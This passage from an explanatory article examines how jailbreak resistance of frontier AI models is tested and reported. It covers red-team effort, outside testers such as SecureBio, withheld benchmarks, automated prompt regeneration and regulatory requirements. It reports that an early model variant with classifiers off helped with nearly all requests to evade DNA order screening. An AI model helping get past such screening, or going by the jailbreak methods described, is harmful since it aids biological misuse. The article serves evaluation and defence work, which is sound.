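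The adaptive test is fairer because its attackers adjust to each model. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test, and I would give that result more weight than the 32.5 points.

鲍's news report on the later GPT-6 Sol and Luna, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, adds that both resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, so their advantage didn't depend on how many attempts the tester allowed.

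### Red-teaming reported as effort

A red-team exercise usually ends when the time runs out, and developers often report how much testing they did instead of an attack success rate. OpenAI called its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 "more intensive than for any earlier release". Human experts and external testers took part, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one GPU) in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many harmful requests.

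The number of hours spent searching doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain. The search found some, and OpenAI describes improving its defences against them. To estimate how many are left, a reader would need to know how quickly the rate of new finds fell as the search went on.

Even when a search finds no jailbreaks, later searches may find many. Suppose a red team works for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If finds come at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 3 per 1,000 hours. If the public then spends 100,000 hours trying, as many as 300 finds would be consistent with the red team's result. This assumes that outsiders have the same skills and ideas as the red team, and some will have better ones. The red team's result supports a claim about how hard the model is to break for people of that skill in that time.

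Developers and outside testers may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Outsiders can use such a list to check whether a reported jailbreak involves something the developer promised to prevent.

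### Outside testers

An outside tester can choose prompts that the developer would not. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. One of its benchmarks tests whether an agent will refuse requests for help in getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while comparable variants of earlier models had refused all of them. With the production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra also refused every request.

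Someone could therefore have truthfully reported a refusal rate of either 2% or 100% for that model. The 100% is what matters for an ordinary user, while the 2% matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. If the classifiers miss a share m of requests, the model complies with a share c, and the two fail independently, the share that gets through is c × m. With m = 1%, that is about 1% when the model complies with 98% of requests, and 0.02% when it complies with 2%. A test in which the classifiers catch everything would not show this difference. In practice, the classifiers and the model may fail on the same prompts, which would make a second layer less useful than this calculation suggests.

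A low refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harm, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio considers this less risky, but warns that a user might apply the help to a harmful input.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and had received updated versions by November 6. The new variant without classifiers refused every request in the benchmark. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the failure SecureBio had found, but weaker evidence of a general repair, because OpenAI knew which kind of request to fix. A new set of similar requests would test whether the repair is general.

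SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio had four days between receiving access and delivering its first findings, and its results cover only biology.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's red-team study of Anthropic models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), is much broader. It covers 7,826 harmful goals, four families of automated attack and three models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). A panel of five judge models re-examined every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This review removes many false alarms, and using the same panel for all three models makes the comparison fairer. But the panel reviewed only apparent successes, so it couldn't recover harmful answers that the initial judge had missed. The large number of goals allows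 precise rates for these four attack families, but a claim about attack families in general would still rest on a sample of four.

### The case for public benchmarks

A bad score on a public benchmark is stronger evidence about a model's safety than a good one. Suppose half of all models are robust, and 95% of robust models have a low attack success rate on the public list. Suppose 60% of fragile models do too, because their developers may have trained on the prompts. A low rate then raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to 61%, while a high rate lowers it to 11%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever fragile models can easily get good scores and robust models rarely get bad ones.

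Fixed tests, whether public or private, are also good at catching regressions. SecureBio noticed the change in GPT-6.2 Astra because it had run the same benchmark on earlier models, and OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. Such checks are necessary because robustness doesn't always carry over to the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. According to its highlights, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

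Anyone can examine a public benchmark. Because the prompts were available, Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench, and Chouldechova and colleagues could object that some "harmful" requests were innocuous. A private benchmark may have just as many faults, but only its owner can find them. Researchers can also run a public benchmark on any model they can access, without the developer's cooperation, and others can repeat the test.

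Making a benchmark public shortens its useful life. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study of benchmark reliability, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. They add that developers can optimise against a public judge as well as public prompts.

### Withholding the attacks

MLCommons publishes its method and, for each model, an overall grade and resilience gap. It also publishes the judge's scoring rules and error rates, and results by hazard and attack category averaged over all models. It withholds the names of the specific attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the judge's component models and thresholds. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see the evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

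Maple and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, publishing finished attacks would help people misuse models, especially open-weight ones that nobody can patch centrally. Second, the more of a benchmark is public, the harder it is to show that a developer didn't train on it. Because nobody can take back published results, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

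MLCommons doesn't publish any model's results for separate hazards or attack categories, so readers can't tell how a particular model fails, and two models with the same gap may have entirely different weaknesses. These results are withheld partly for secrecy, but also because Maple and colleagues decided that results this sensitive should have margins of error. The benchmark can't yet provide adequate ones because its judge makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and each hazard has just 24 seed prompts. They plan to publish more detail once these problems are solved.

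Withholding the prompts also doesn't make the attacks new, and a developer who trained against the published literature may have covered most of them.

Private benchmarks have a further problem if developers can withhold bad results. MLCommons has a policy on when a developer may decline publication and on naming the withheld systems. In version 1.0, a developer could decline only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did. If commercial developers could decline more freely, the published scores would overrepresent good results, and readers would need a list of the withheld systems to notice.

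### Regenerating the prompts

Another remedy is to replace the prompts before they become outdated. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They run existing attacks against four small open models to turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of disguised prompts. An algorithm then picks the prompts that work best on those four models, and every other model receives the same list. To produce a new edition, a tester reruns the process with different random choices or adds newer attacks and models.

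The table compares three ways of choosing single-turn prompts, using ten models that weren't used to build the benchmark. Two models count as distinguishable if their 95% intervals don't overlap. The counts of pairs are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompts | Mean attack success rate | Distinguishable pairs of models | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
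| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Prompts that beat the most practice models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |

The prompts transferred well to other models. Choosing them by their success on four small models raised the mean success rate on the ten other models by 29 points compared with choosing at random. The ten were varied, but they included newer and larger relatives of the original four, and Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer best between similar models. The average may therefore overstate how well the prompts work on unrelated models.

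The most successful prompts were the least useful for ranking models because they work on nearly all of them. Testers who want a ranking should choose prompts at random or use the best one for each request, though they may prefer the hardest prompts when looking for weaknesses in a single model.

The regenerated prompts are disguised and HarmBench's own requests are plain, so the 63-point difference between HarmBench and the hardest list doesn't measure contamination. A new edition has new wording but no new kinds of attack, because its harmful goals come from HarmBench and its disguises come from published methods. Regeneration therefore protects a test against memorised prompts, but it doesn't show how a model would do against an unpublished kind of attack.

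It could, however, cheaply supply enough prompts for a random split into public and private halves, which would test for memorisation.

### Keeping scores comparable when tests change

Each new edition of a benchmark may be harder or easier than the last, so a new model can have a higher attack success rate than an old one and still be safer. Suppose an old model has an attack success rate of 62% on the first edition and a new model has 70% on the second. If a reference model went from 60% to 75% between editions, the second edition is harder, and the new model is probably safer. One reference model isn't enough to be sure, because models have different weaknesses.

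OpenAI has changed its own tests for similar reasons. It introduced harder prompts based on real conversations after its standard safety tests became too easy, and it dropped two prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated. It reruns earlier models on the current tests and warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable. Readers can fairly compare the models within each card, but they can't follow scores over a long series of cards. Outsiders also can't check whether a new model would have failed one of the retired tests.

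The cards also change after publication, so a score needs a date as well as a model name. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores nineteen days after publication because of a misconfigured test, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) notes that Google may update its cards as a model is revised.

### Official requirements

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also expects independent outside evaluators to take part, with some exceptions.

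NIST's report and the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software, both described earlier, can help a developer calculate sound error bars, but neither defines a passing score.

Voluntary standards cover testers' reporting in more detail. SecureBio reviewed its own assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent evaluations. MLCommons has contributed advice on responsible disclosure to the international standard ISO/IEC 42119-8.

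### What to look for in a claim

- The exact model version and the date of the test.
- Who wrote the prompts, and whether the developer trained on them or on the attacker that produced them.
- Separate rates for familiar and held-out attacks, with some account of how the two differ.
- The number of prompts, the attempts allowed for each goal, and an error bar that reflects how the prompts are grouped.
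- Results with outside filters both off and on, and the system prompt used.
- The judge's error rates on answers like those in the test, checked by people.
- How often the model refuses harmless requests in the same disguises.
- Whether an outside tester chose the methods and was free to publish a bad result.
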